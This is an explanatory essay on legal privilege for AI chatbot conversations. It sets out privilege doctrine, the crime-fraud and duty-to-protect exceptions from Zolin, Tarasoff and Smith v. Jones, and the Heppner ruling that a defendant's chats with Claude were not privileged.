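# Legal privilege for AI conversations and its conflict with safety monitoring

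## How legal privilege works and what happens to a chatbot conversation

A legal privilege is a right to keep certain confidential communications from courts, prosecutors and opponents in a lawsuit, even when they would help establish the truth. English and American courts have protected conversations between clients and lawyers for centuries, and all American federal courts have protected conversations between patients and psychotherapists since 1996. Conversations with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have no privilege of their own. People nonetheless ask chatbots for legal, medical and emotional advice, and the companies that run them (the providers) store the conversations, scan them for dangerous use and sometimes report users to the police. Whether the law should protect these conversations, and whether providers could still scan them if it did, depends partly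 on what a privilege is and on the reasons courts have given for granting one.

### Four protections that people confuse

American courts can order anyone with relevant knowledge to testify, and each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A privilege is an exception to these duties, and the secrecy it protects can harm other people. *Ignorance of the Rules of Omission* (Wexler, 2023) opens with the case of Alton Logan, who spent 26 years in prison for a murder he did not commit while a lawyer, Dale Coventry, kept his client's confession to it in a box under his bed. Coventry believed that attorney-client privilege covered the confession and that his duty of confidentiality to his client outweighed Logan's freedom.

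Coventry was relying on two separate rules. A duty of confidentiality forbids a professional, such as a lawyer, to repeat a client's secrets to others. A privilege protects those secrets when a court or an opponent demands them. Confidentiality often exists without privilege. Most American courts recognise no privilege between accountants and their clients, so an accountant who has promised secrecy may still have to hand over a client's papers in response to a subpoena (a legal order to testify or produce records). Similarly, a chat provider can promise in its privacy policy not to publish a user's messages, but a judge can still order the company to produce them.

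Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares in anticipation of litigation, such as interview notes or a draft list of arguments. The Supreme Court established it in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), reasoning that lawyers would stop writing things down if the other side could read them. It is weaker than a privilege because an opponent in a federal civil case can obtain the material by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. Courts guard a lawyer's own theories and impressions more closely. The protection is broader than a privilege in another way. Roth and Wexler point out in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026) that the federal civil rule covers documents "by or for" a party, so a person can create work product without a lawyer's involvement, though some courts have held otherwise.

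The Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains evidence. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and in most cases the police must persuade a judge that they have probable cause before they search a home or read someone's stored messages. Because it restrains the government, it ordinarily doesn't apply to an opponent in a civil suit or a company reading records on its own servers. A privilege does not stop a valid warrant. Roth and Wexler cite a 2025 federal decision which found that courts had uniformly refused to let users block warrants for their online records by claiming privilege in advance. Privileged material is instead protected after the seizure, when a judge may appoint a special master, a neutral outsider who sorts protected documents from the rest, or the government may assign the sorting to a separate "privilege team".

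### What a client has to show

Attorney-client privilege covers only communications, so a lawyer who merely saw a client do something has no privileged knowledge of it. The communication must be between the client and the lawyer, or in some circumstances their agents. The client must treat it as confidential, and its purpose must be to facilitate legal services. Imwinkelried, in *The Predominant or Primary Purpose Test* (2026), finds that every privilege for communications requires a confidential exchange between people in a certain kind of relationship, and that the exchange must relate to that relationship. If two old football teammates reminisce at a school reunion, their conversation is not privileged just because one of them became a lawyer. Courts disagree about how strongly a communication must be connected to the lawyer-client relationship when the client has several motives, as when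 a company president consults an in-house lawyer who is also a trusted business adviser.

The privilege can cover conversations with someone who is not a lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended it to a client's talks with an accountant whose help was "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the lawyer's advice. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter, and it did not matter to the court whether the lawyer or the client had brought the interpreter. Other courts apply the test more strictly and say that mere convenience is not enough. According to Roth and Wexler, a client meets the secrecy requirement by taking reasonable steps to keep the exchange private, and a client who confides in an impostor keeps the privilege if she reasonably believed he was a lawyer.

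The privilege belongs to the client, and only the client can give it up. Whoever claims it must prove that it applies; *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, a treatise chapter, gives the same rule for therapy. Waiver is the loss of the protection because its holder disclosed the material. A client who shares her lawyer's advice with a friend has probably waived the privilege, but a lawyer who sends an email to the wrong address generally has not waived it for her. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, an accidental disclosure in a federal proceeding does not waive the privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. If the disclosure was deliberate, the waiver may extend to other communications on the same subject where fairness requires the court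 to consider them together.

Suppose a tenant tells her lawyer in confidence that she missed the March rent, and that night writes the same thing in her diary. If the landlord sues, his lawyer cannot make her repeat what she told her own lawyer. He can ask her under oath whether she paid in March, and she has to answer, because the privilege covers the communication and not the fact. He can also demand the diary, because the entry was not a communication to a lawyer. Writing it did not waive the privilege for her conversation with her lawyer. (Roth and Wexler make the same point with a bank robber's diary.) The entry might be protected if she had written it as notes for her next meeting with the lawyer. A federal court in Washington protected notes that a client had made in Farsi for that purpose.

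Litigants still misunderstand the distinction between facts and communications. *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited that distinction when she sought the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. Facts are open to discovery, but a lawyer's written account of them may not be.

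The law professor Jonah Perlin argues in Bloomberg Law's *No, Generative AI Didn't Just Kill the Attorney-Client Privilege* (2025) that a chatbot prompt, like a diary entry, isn't privileged because no lawyer receives it, however secure the software. Roth and Wexler agree that a confession typed into a chatbot doesn't become privileged because the user told a lawyer the same thing earlier. But they disagree with Perlin about chatbot exchanges that a client needs in order to get proper help from her lawyer. They would treat those like the talks with the accountant in *Kovel*, which can be privileged.

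### Why courts accept the loss of evidence

The usual justification is candour. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, had wanted to abolish most privileges, and thought the lawyer's privilege useless to the innocent, who have nothing to fear from what their lawyers might reveal. John Henry Wigmore, the most influential American scholar of evidence, shared much of his suspicion but proposed a test instead. Imwinkelried sets out its four conditions:

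1. The people involved must communicate in the confidence that nobody will disclose what they say.
2. That confidentiality must be essential to the relationship.
3. The community must regard the relationship as one to be "sedulously fostered".
4. Disclosure must do more harm to the relationship than good to the litigation.

The argument depends mostly on the second condition. If the tenant would have told her lawyer nothing without a privilege, a court that respects the privilege loses no evidence. This reasoning applies only to statements that clients make because of the privilege, so the court does lose evidence when a client would have spoken anyway.

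In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a company. Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying government officials to win business. The company's lawyers sent questionnaires to its foreign managers and interviewed dozens of employees, and the tax authorities then demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior executives who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because lawyers need information from whoever has it. It added that the government was no worse off than if the conversations had never happened, since it had a list of the employees and had already interviewed about 25 of them. The justices also wanted clients to be able to predict, when they speak, whether the privilege will hold, because an uncertain privilege "is little better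 than no privilege at all".

The need for certainty also decided a harder case, *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), in which the client had died. Vincent Foster, a deputy White House counsel, met a lawyer in July 1993 about possible investigations into the firing of White House travel staff, and killed himself nine days later. The lawyer had taken three pages of notes, and one of the first entries was the word "privileged", according to Coppolo's (1998) *Attorney-Client Privilege*, a summary for Connecticut's legislature. A federal grand jury sought the notes. The appeals court would have let judges weigh their importance to a criminal case against a dead client's interest in secrecy. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that clients may fear for their reputations or their families after death, and cannot know while they are talking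 whether their words will later matter to a prosecutor.

O'Connor (1998), dissenting in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States*, answered that a client's death weakens the case for privilege. Prosecutors can grant a living client immunity and make him testify, but after he dies, his lawyer may be the only remaining source for what he knew. She worried most about an innocent defendant who needs a dead client's confession. Her worry had a basis in an Arizona case. By Wexler's account, Bill Macumber spent 37 years in prison although a lawyer had come forward to say that his own client, by then dead, had confessed to the crime. Arizona's supreme court held that the privilege barred the lawyer from testifying.

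The theory that privilege encourages candour also rests on a doubtful factual assumption. Imwinkelried (2023), in *An Essay on Drafting Evidence Legislation and Rules*, reports that empirical studies since the 1960s have undermined Wigmore's picture of a public preoccupied with future lawsuits. Many people are so troubled by their immediate problem that they would seek help even without an absolute privilege. This is a problem for any defence of a chatbot privilege based on candour alone. Users already confide in chatbots without a privilege, so a new one would put evidence that would exist anyway out of reach, and only the additional confidences it encouraged would support the candour argument.

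The other justification is moral and does not depend on how people respond to incentives. Early English courts spoke of the lawyer's honour and the treachery of betraying a client. The modern version focuses on the client's dignity. Imwinkelried has argued, as Roth and Wexler summarise him, that privileges protect personhood by creating private enclaves in which someone can trust an expert adviser. On this view, a person in legal trouble should have at least one person on their side to talk to. The casebook commentary *Privileges in General* quotes a related argument made by the law professor Thomas Krattenmaker in 1973. He described privacy as control over who learns what about oneself, and forced disclosure as the loss of that control, whether or not it deters anyone from speaking.

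The dignity theory would justify privilege for more relationships than the candour theory, and its limits are harder to define. The commentary asks why it would not also cover best friends, or a grandmother and her grandson. Krattenmaker accepted much of this extension. He proposed a general privilege for confidences between people in close personal trust, but a qualified one that a court could override when it needed the testimony. A qualified privilege is harder to defend under the candour theory, because people may keep quiet if they cannot predict whether a court will override it.

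### How a federal court creates a privilege

American federal law has no complete list of privileges. In the early 1970s the Supreme Court sent Congress draft rules of evidence that defined nine privileges. Congress rejected those definitions and enacted Rule 501 instead. The rule leaves privilege to the common law, which federal judges develop "in the light of reason and experience", unless the Constitution, a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. In civil cases decided under state law, state privileges apply. A new privilege can therefore come from a federal judge, from Congress or, for state-law claims, from a state.

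The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) is the leading example of a privilege that judges created under this rule. Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen in 1991 while answering a call about a fight. She said he was about to stab another man, but his relatives said he was unarmed. Allen's family sued, learned that Redmond had since attended about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker, and asked for Beyer's notes. Redmond and Beyer defied the trial judge's order to disclose them, so the judge told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond. The jury awarded the family $545,000.

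The Supreme Court held that the notes were privileged. The majority reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that the mental health of citizens is a public good. It also said courts would lose little evidence, because without a privilege patients would never make many of the admissions that litigants seek. All 50 states already had some form of therapy privilege, and the justices took this as evidence of "reason and experience". They extended the new privilege to social workers, partly because social workers often treat people who cannot afford a psychiatrist. They again refused to let trial judges weigh privacy against the need for evidence case by case. A footnote left room for an exception where only the therapist's disclosure could avert serious harm.

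Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, objected that the majority had not mentioned the "purchase price: occasional injustice". He asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed, if patients would not speak without one. He also noticed a shift in the question, which he illustrated with the lawyer's privilege. That privilege attaches to a profession, he wrote, and not to a kind of advice. Renaming it a "legal advisor" privilege would make an extension to accountants and tax advisers look natural, though it would be a long step.

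Advocates of a chatbot privilege would have to extend *Jaffee*. The Court's concern for people who cannot afford expensive professionals helps their case, but the holding covers *licensed* psychotherapists, and a judge who wanted to apply it to chatbots would not have the support of statutes in all 50 states, as the *Jaffee* Court did. Roth and Wexler note that any federal district judge could still recognise an AI privilege under Rule 501. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly called for one.

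### One message and the people who may want it

The tenant now asks ChatGPT whether her landlord can evict her over the March rent. Her phone sends the message to the provider's servers, where the model generates a reply, and the provider stores both in a chat log. Software may scan the exchange for dangerous or forbidden use. If it flags the exchange, an employee may read the conversation, close the account or, in a serious case, refer it to the police. Later, a subpoena or warrant may compel the provider to disclose whatever it still holds. Copies can also turn up elsewhere. In *United States v. Heppner*, federal agents found a defendant's chats with Claude while searching his computer, and Perlin recalls that Google indexed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a link, so strangers could find them.

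The landlord, the obvious person to want the log, would normally demand it from the tenant in discovery, and she could claim privilege or work product protection. The state may also want it as evidence of a crime. The Fourth Amendment governs a search by police or prosecutors, and any privilege limits what they may do with the results.

The chatbot provider already has the user's conversations and may want to read them to catch misuse, improve its product or defend itself in court. A traditional privilege blocks compelled disclosure and use in evidence, but it would not by itself stop the provider's staff from reading the conversations. Any limit on that would have to come from the provider's contract with the user, privacy law or new terms written into the privilege.

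If the tenant had instead typed that she meant to set fire to the landlord's house, the landlord would need a warning far more than evidence. He could not subpoena a conversation he didn't know about, so his safety would depend on whether someone at the provider saw the message, took it seriously and decided to tell somebody.

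## When privilege gives way to crime and danger: Zolin, Tarasoff and Smith v. Jones

If the tenant had told a lawyer or a therapist, instead of a chatbot, that she meant to burn down the landlord's house, the lawyer could have warned him in most American states, and the therapist would have had to act to protect him in many. Neither rule determines whether a jury could later hear what she said. If she had asked the lawyer how to make the fire look like an accident, attorney-client privilege would not have covered the request.

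### Asking for help with a crime

Legal privilege protects what a client tells her lawyer about a crime she has already committed, but not her requests for help in committing a new one. This crime-fraud exception follows from the reason for the privilege. A lawyer defending someone accused of forging a rent receipt needs to know the truth, but the courts have no reason to protect a request for help with a better forgery for next month's hearing. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the leading American decision, Justice Harry Blackmun of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted Wigmore's wording that the reason for secrecy stops operating where the advice concerns "future wrongdoing". Helping a client hide an old crime, for instance by destroying records, counts as helping with a new one.

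The crime-fraud exception depends on the client's purpose, so it applies even when the lawyer suspects nothing. In 2017 a federal judge in Washington used it to make a lawyer for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, testify to a grand jury about letters she had sent to the Justice Department for him. Prosecutors had evidence that he had given her false information. The exception can also defeat work-product protection, and Richmond's *Understanding the Crime–Fraud Exception to the Attorney–Client Privilege and Work Product Immunity* covers both protections. Merely asking whether a plan is legal does not trigger the exception, and the courts intended the privilege to protect a client who drops a plan after learning that it is illegal.

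Proving a client's purpose is difficult because the best evidence is usually the conversation itself. This problem arose in *Zolin*, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, and wanted two tapes of confidential talks with lawyers. Hubbard's secretary had given the tapes to Gerald Armstrong, thinking they were blank. The church later accused Armstrong of taking its materials unlawfully, and the tapes ended up with the clerk of a Los Angeles court. The IRS also had partial transcripts from a confidential source. The trial judge read these, found signs of past fraud but "no clear indication that future fraud or crime is being planned", and declined to listen to the tapes. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the government had to prove the exception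 with evidence independent of the conversations.

The Supreme Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's rule without dissent. Blackmun wrote that if judges could never look at a disputed conversation, many blatant abuses would go unproved, especially where a client slips an illegal proposal into an otherwise legitimate relationship. California's courts did have such a rule, and in the Scientology dispute a state judge who could not consider what was on the tapes had already found the outside evidence too weak.

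The justices also did not want judges to read privileged files whenever an opponent asked. They worried about fishing expeditions, about the burden on trial courts and about clients who would speak less freely. So they set a procedure with two steps:

1. Whoever attacks the privilege must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that a private reading may reveal proof of a crime or fraud. Any lawfully obtained evidence will do if no court has found it privileged.
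2. The judge may then read the material alone (in camera), after considering how much of it there is, how important it is to the case and how likely it is to establish the exception.

The first step is deliberately easy because a judge's private reading intrudes less than publication. It also leaves the privilege intact, so the material stays secret if the judge finds no crime or fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide how much proof is ultimately needed to defeat the privilege. On remand in June 1990, the Ninth Circuit held that the tapes of two meetings fell within the exception, according to a later brief to the Supreme Court by the Justice Department (1990).

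This procedure helps only someone who already has grounds for suspicion and a case in court. A person who doesn't know she is in danger has neither, and depends on the adviser to act.

### The therapist's duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital and wrote to the campus police for help confining him. Officers picked Poddar up, decided he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, ordered the destruction of Moore's notes and told staff not to have Poddar confined.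 Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on October 27.

Her parents sued, and the Supreme Court of California let their claim go forward in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The case had not reached trial, so the judges assumed the parents' account was true. American law ordinarily imposes no duty to control another person or to warn others about him, but the majority relied on an exception for people who have a special relationship with the dangerous person. Courts had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. The majority held that a therapist must likewise use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if he determines, or under the standards of his profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence.

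This duty is broader than its usual name, the "duty to warn", suggests. Depending on the facts, a therapist may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. Calling the police is not always enough. Moore had called them, and the court still allowed the parents to argue that he and his colleagues should also have warned Tarasoff. The police owed her no duty, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

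The therapists objected mainly that treatment depends on secrecy and that they cannot predict violence. The majority accepted that treatment depends on secrecy but held that a patient's secrets lose their protection when a therapist has to reveal them to keep other people safe: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, since patients voice many and carry out few, and to be discreet when they did reveal one. On prediction, the American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that the risk of unnecessary warnings was acceptable given the lives they might save, and that a warning, unlike confinement, does not take away the patient's liberty.

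Justice Stanley Mosk agreed only because Moore had predicted the killing. He wrote that holding therapists liable for violence they *should* have predicted would lead into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Justice William Clark, dissenting, thought the new duty would make violence more common because some dangerous people would avoid therapy and others would hide their thoughts from their therapists. Those who spoke openly might stop trusting a therapist who reported them, and so lose the benefit of treatment. Clark also expected therapists who feared lawsuits to commit harmless patients to hospitals.

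Other states adopted different rules. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) reports that all but 13 had passed statutes on the subject, some requiring a warning and others only permitting one. Tennessee obliges therapists to act on serious threats against identifiable people. Oregon allows them to disclose "a clear and immediate danger" but leaves the judgement to them. Texas lets therapists tell the police or medical staff, but its supreme court refused in 1999 to make them liable for failing to warn a victim.

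### What a lawyer may reveal

Many therapists have a duty to act when a patient poses a danger to others, but lawyers are usually only permitted to disclose a danger. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6(b)(1), which most states have adopted in some form, lets a lawyer reveal a client's confidences as far as the lawyer reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The rule applies even if the harm is not a crime or the client is not its cause. Some states go further and require disclosure. *Revisiting the Crime-Fraud Exception* (2009) notes that another permission in the model rules tracks the crime-fraud exception. These rules would not clearly have allowed Dale Coventry to speak up for Alton Logan, because it is doubtful that an innocent man's imprisonment counts as bodily harm.

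A Massachusetts case shows how a lawyer's permission to report a threat fits with the privilege. In 1994 a man facing eviction told his legal-aid lawyer, Jeffrey Purcell, that he was going to burn down the apartment building. Purcell told the police, who found gasoline and bottles with wicks. Prosecutors charged the man with attempted arson and wanted Purcell to testify. In *Purcell v. District Attorney* (1997) the state's highest court agreed that Purcell had been free to report the threat. But it held that the privilege still covered the conversation unless the client had been seeking help with the crime, and that merely telling a lawyer about a planned crime doesn't count as seeking help.

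Canada's leading case also began with a defence lawyer learning of a threat. Court papers call the client Jones and the psychiatrist Smith. According to Renke's *Secrets and Lives* (1999), police had charged Jones with the aggravated sexual assault of a prostitute in Vancouver. His lawyer hired Smith to help prepare the case and told Jones that privilege would cover whatever he told Smith. In a 90-minute interview in July 1997, Jones said he had meant to kill the woman as a trial run for killing others. He had prepared his basement and arranged his holiday around the crime. The next day, Smith told the lawyer that Jones would more likely than not act on his fantasies unless he were treated. Jones then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. When Smith learned that nobody would tell the sentencing judge about his concerns, he asked a court for permission to disclose them.

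The Supreme Court of Canada's *Jones v. Smith* (1999), usually cited as *Smith v. Jones*, granted it. All nine judges accepted that public safety can override the privilege between a lawyer and a client, which in this case extended to the expert the lawyer had hired. They looked at three factors, which a court weighs together:

- **Clarity:** there must be a clear risk to an identifiable person or group.
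- **Seriousness:** the risk must be of death or serious bodily harm, which can include serious psychological harm.
- **Imminence:** the danger must be urgent, though the judges set no deadline.

Jones's plans were detailed, his intended victims were prostitutes in one district of Vancouver, and he had kept visiting that district in breach of his bail. Even then, Smith could reveal only what was needed to protect them. The judges split six to three over how much that included. The majority let him repeat Jones's confession along with his own opinion that Jones was dangerous. The dissenters would have allowed only the opinion, so that Smith could warn of the danger without giving prosecutors a confession.

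This exception is wider than the one in *Zolin* because it covered Jones even though he had not asked anyone to help him commit a crime. Renke points out that a statement purely about the past can qualify if it implies that the speaker will hurt someone in future. Jones's account of the 1996 attack was a confession to a past crime, which the privilege normally protects most firmly, but it was also good evidence of what he would do next. In a case like his, a court that protects statements about the past cannot act on all the evidence of future harm.

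Renke agreed with the result but thought the guidance was poor. The trial judge had ordered Smith to tell the authorities, and the appeal court had changed the order into a permission. The Supreme Court left the permission in place without deciding whether a professional in Smith's position *must* speak. The majority also blurred imminence with seriousness and said little about how probable the harm had to be. At one point it seemed to accept "some evidence" of imminence, a standard that many accused people would meet. Renke would have required reasonable and probable grounds to believe that the client would kill or seriously injure someone. He also asked about disasters without direct violence, such as a client's plan to destroy every stock exchange's data. The majority had said only that crimes like fraud and counterfeiting would not qualify.

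The Supreme Court of Canada also said that the privilege must yield when an accused person needs the information to defend himself, an exception that might have helped Bill Macumber in Arizona. In *R. v. Fox* (2026), the court considered a related exception for lawyers who need a client's confidences to defend themselves.

### A warning is not testimony

A prosecutor may soon contact a therapist who warns a victim. In the federal cases, this has often happened because the patient threatened an official during therapy, and such a threat is itself a crime. In footnote 19 of *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court said that the therapy privilege must give way if, for example, a serious threat of harm "can be averted only by means of a disclosure by the therapist". The justices did not say whether they meant a call to the victim, testimony at a criminal trial or both. In a position statement, the American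 Psychiatric Association (2010) described the federal appeals courts as split, with two reading the footnote as creating a dangerous-patient exception.

The Tenth Circuit was the first to recognise the exception, in *United States v. Glass* (1998). Glass had told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill the President. The court held that a therapist may testify about a threat that was serious when the patient made it, if disclosure was the only way to avert the harm. It still ruled for Glass, because his therapist had released him after hearing the threat, so the judges did not think it could have been serious, and because the government had not shown that disclosure was the only way to protect the President.

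The Sixth Circuit rejected the exception in *United States v. Hayes* (2000). Roy Lee Hayes, a postal worker with severe depression and psychotic symptoms, told several therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor, Veda Odle. One of them, the social worker James Van Dyke, heard a detailed plan that included the layout of Odle's home, and warned her the next day after taking legal advice. Prosecutors charged Hayes with threatening a federal official, based on what he had said in therapy. The trial judge excluded the evidence and dismissed the case, and the appeals court agreed, two to one.

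The majority saw little connection between a therapist warning of a patient's threat and testifying about it at trial. A warning protects someone from an attack that may be about to happen. By the time of a trial, the patient is unlikely to carry out the threat, so the testimony serves mainly to punish him. The judges read footnote 19 as referring to hearings at which a therapist testifies to have a dangerous patient committed to hospital, where treatment can continue. They also objected that the test in *Glass* would make a patient's freedom depend on how competently his therapist had handled the threat.

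The Ninth Circuit took the same side in *United States v. Chase* (2003), as did the Eighth Circuit in *United States v. Ghane* (2012). Steven Chase had shown his psychiatrist, Kay Dieter, a list of people he thought about killing, including two FBI agents. The Ninth Circuit held that Dieter was right to tell the police but should not have testified. The judges reasoned that state law had lifted her duty of confidentiality but had not affected the federal privilege. They compared a patient's past threat to a bank robbery he committed a week earlier. The court still upheld Chase's conviction because it rested on a separate threat to a clinic's telephone operator, and the jury had acquitted him of the threats he made in therapy.

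Montiel, writing in the *Southern Illinois University Law Journal*, argues for an exception where the patient's statement is itself a crime. Without one, Montiel argues, federal courts become the "occasional instruments of injustice" that Scalia warned of in his *Jaffee* dissent. Canadian law already takes a similar approach to lawyers' clients, whose communications are not privileged if they are criminal in themselves, such as a fraudulent application for legal aid. Prosecutors could convict Chase without his psychiatrist's testimony, but the case against Hayes collapsed without such testimony. Before *Tarasoff*, California's legislature had already adopted an evidence code that removes the privilege in state courts when a therapist reasonably believes that a patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm.

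In *USA v. Auster* (2008), John Auster had told his therapist that he would take violent revenge on the managers of his workers' compensation claim unless they kept paying him. The Fifth Circuit held that the threat was not privileged because Auster knew the therapist would pass it on, and so had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

*Auster* is hard to reconcile with *Hayes* and *Chase*. In those cases, Van Dyke and Dieter had also told their patients that serious threats would not stay secret, yet both patients kept the privilege. The cases may differ because Auster was in effect using his therapist to deliver a demand. If knowing that a threat might be reported is enough to lose the privilege, a professional could end the privilege for threats by giving notice, and perhaps a chat service could do the same by telling its users about monitoring.

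### Do warning duties silence patients?

The *Hayes* majority assumed that a duty to warn has at most a "marginal effect" on what patients say, but that the prospect of testimony would probably stop them from speaking openly. Clark had expected the warnings alone to do great damage. Edwards (2014), an economist, tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* using homicide rates. States had adopted their laws at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in homicide where therapists had to warn with changes elsewhere. His fixed-effects model removed lasting differences between states, such as a consistently higher murder rate in one. He found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4 (such rates normally count deaths per 100,000 people), or 5 percent. The result held when he changed the model, and in falsification tests, which look for an effect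 where there should be none.

If Edwards is right, the duty causes more deaths than it prevents, and the Sixth Circuit was wrong to think that warnings do little harm. But a 5 percent rise in all homicides is suspiciously large. The additional killers would have to be mostly people who avoided therapy, hid their intentions in it or couldn't find a therapist willing to treat them. Researchers commonly attribute only about 4 percent of American violence to serious mental illness. Therapists also treat people without such illnesses, but changes in therapy alone still don't easily explain such a large rise.

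The timing of the laws is another problem. American homicide rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, at different times in different places, and a fixed-effects model cannot remove a local crime wave that coincided with a new law. Econometricians have also shown since 2014 that these models can give misleading averages when states adopt a policy in different years and its effect changes over time. The estimate may also have changed between versions. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a blog post hostile to the duty, gave the 9 percent figure in its headline and reproduced the abstract of an early draft, whereas *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), a doctoral dissertation, already gave 5 percent.

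Even a correct estimate would not show that patients had stopped talking. The early draft suggested that therapists might avoid the most dangerous patients for fear of liability. This could raise the homicide rate even if no patient became less candid.

The appeals cases offer more direct evidence about candour, though only from two people. Van Dyke said he told Hayes at their first meeting, in March 1998, that he would have to warn anyone in serious danger. Three weeks later Hayes described his plan to kill Odle in detail. Dieter gave Chase a similar warning in August 1999, and in October he told her that he had located all but four of the people on his list. Patients who stopped confiding after such a warning would not appear in cases like these, so the two men may be unusual. Still, their behaviour fits the studies Imwinkelried cites, in which troubled people seek help even without a promise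 of absolute secrecy.

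## United States v. Heppner: a defendant's chats with Claude

The exceptions for crime and danger matter only if a privilege exists. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, ruled that no privilege covered Bradley Heppner's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had worked on his defence in those conversations. Rakoff knew of no earlier case on the question.

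### The 31 documents

Heppner had been an executive of GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million through undisclosed deals with private companies he controlled. In 2025 he received a grand jury subpoena, and his lawyers' talks with the government made it clear that he was the target of the investigation. He then used Claude to write reports on the factual and legal arguments he might make against the expected charges. His lawyers later said that he had typed in information he learned from them, that he made the reports in order to talk to them, and that he afterwards shared the contents with them.

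A grand jury indicted Heppner on October 28, 2025, for securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy, lying to auditors and falsifying corporate records. A week later, FBI agents searched his home under a warrant and took papers and electronic devices. These included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed privilege over all of these documents. In their privilege log, they described the AI's analysis as "conveying facts to counsel", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The government agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled.

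His lawyers also conceded that they had never told him to use Claude, which hurt him on almost every point that followed. On February 6 prosecutors asked for a ruling that the documents were not protected, arguing that the chats were not confidential and that Heppner had not made them to get legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff granted the motion from the bench on February 10 and gave his reasons in writing a week later.

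### Rakoff's reasons

Federal judges in New York must follow the Second Circuit, the regional appeals court. Its test for attorney-client privilege has three elements: a communication between client and lawyer, confidentiality, and the purpose of getting or giving legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) found that the documents lacked at least two of these elements and perhaps all three.

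Rakoff first reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the claim. A conversation about a legal problem between two people who aren't lawyers is not privileged, and he thought the same rule applied to Heppner and Claude. Some commentators had compared chatbots to online word processors, but Rakoff replied that typing something into a word processor does not make it privileged either. He added that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", quoting the law professor Ira Robbins.

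However, Claude's lack of a law licence cannot by itself settle whether the chats were privileged. Courts have protected notes that a client wrote for a meeting with her lawyer, even though she was not talking to a lawyer as she wrote them. Rakoff did not deny this, but he distinguished Heppner's documents because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". His answer to the defence's best argument therefore depended on the second element, confidentiality.

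For that element, Rakoff relied mainly on Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company told users that it collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used this data for training, and might disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected the chats to stay confidential.

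Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the outcome but think Rakoff should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer. Lawyers who keep client files with Google or Microsoft, under terms much like Anthropic's, would then have had less to worry about. Curl and Kshirsagar argue that Heppner would probably have lost even if he had written the same material on a legal pad and the FBI had taken it from his desk. That is doubtful if he wrote the notes for his lawyers. To reject a privilege claim over such notes, Rakoff needed a further reason, which he found in Anthropic's privacy policy.

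Rakoff called the third element, purpose, "perhaps" a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel". Because the lawyers had not told him to use Claude, Rakoff held that what mattered was whether Heppner wanted legal advice *from Claude*. He noted that Claude says it does not give legal advice. When prosecutors asked it about this, Claude replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

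This is the weakest part of the opinion. Heppner's claim would have been worse if he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, because the privilege protects efforts to get advice from a lawyer. Under the element as Rakoff first stated it, he should have asked whether Heppner was preparing to consult his lawyers. Claude's answer to the prosecutors is also little evidence of what Heppner intended months earlier.

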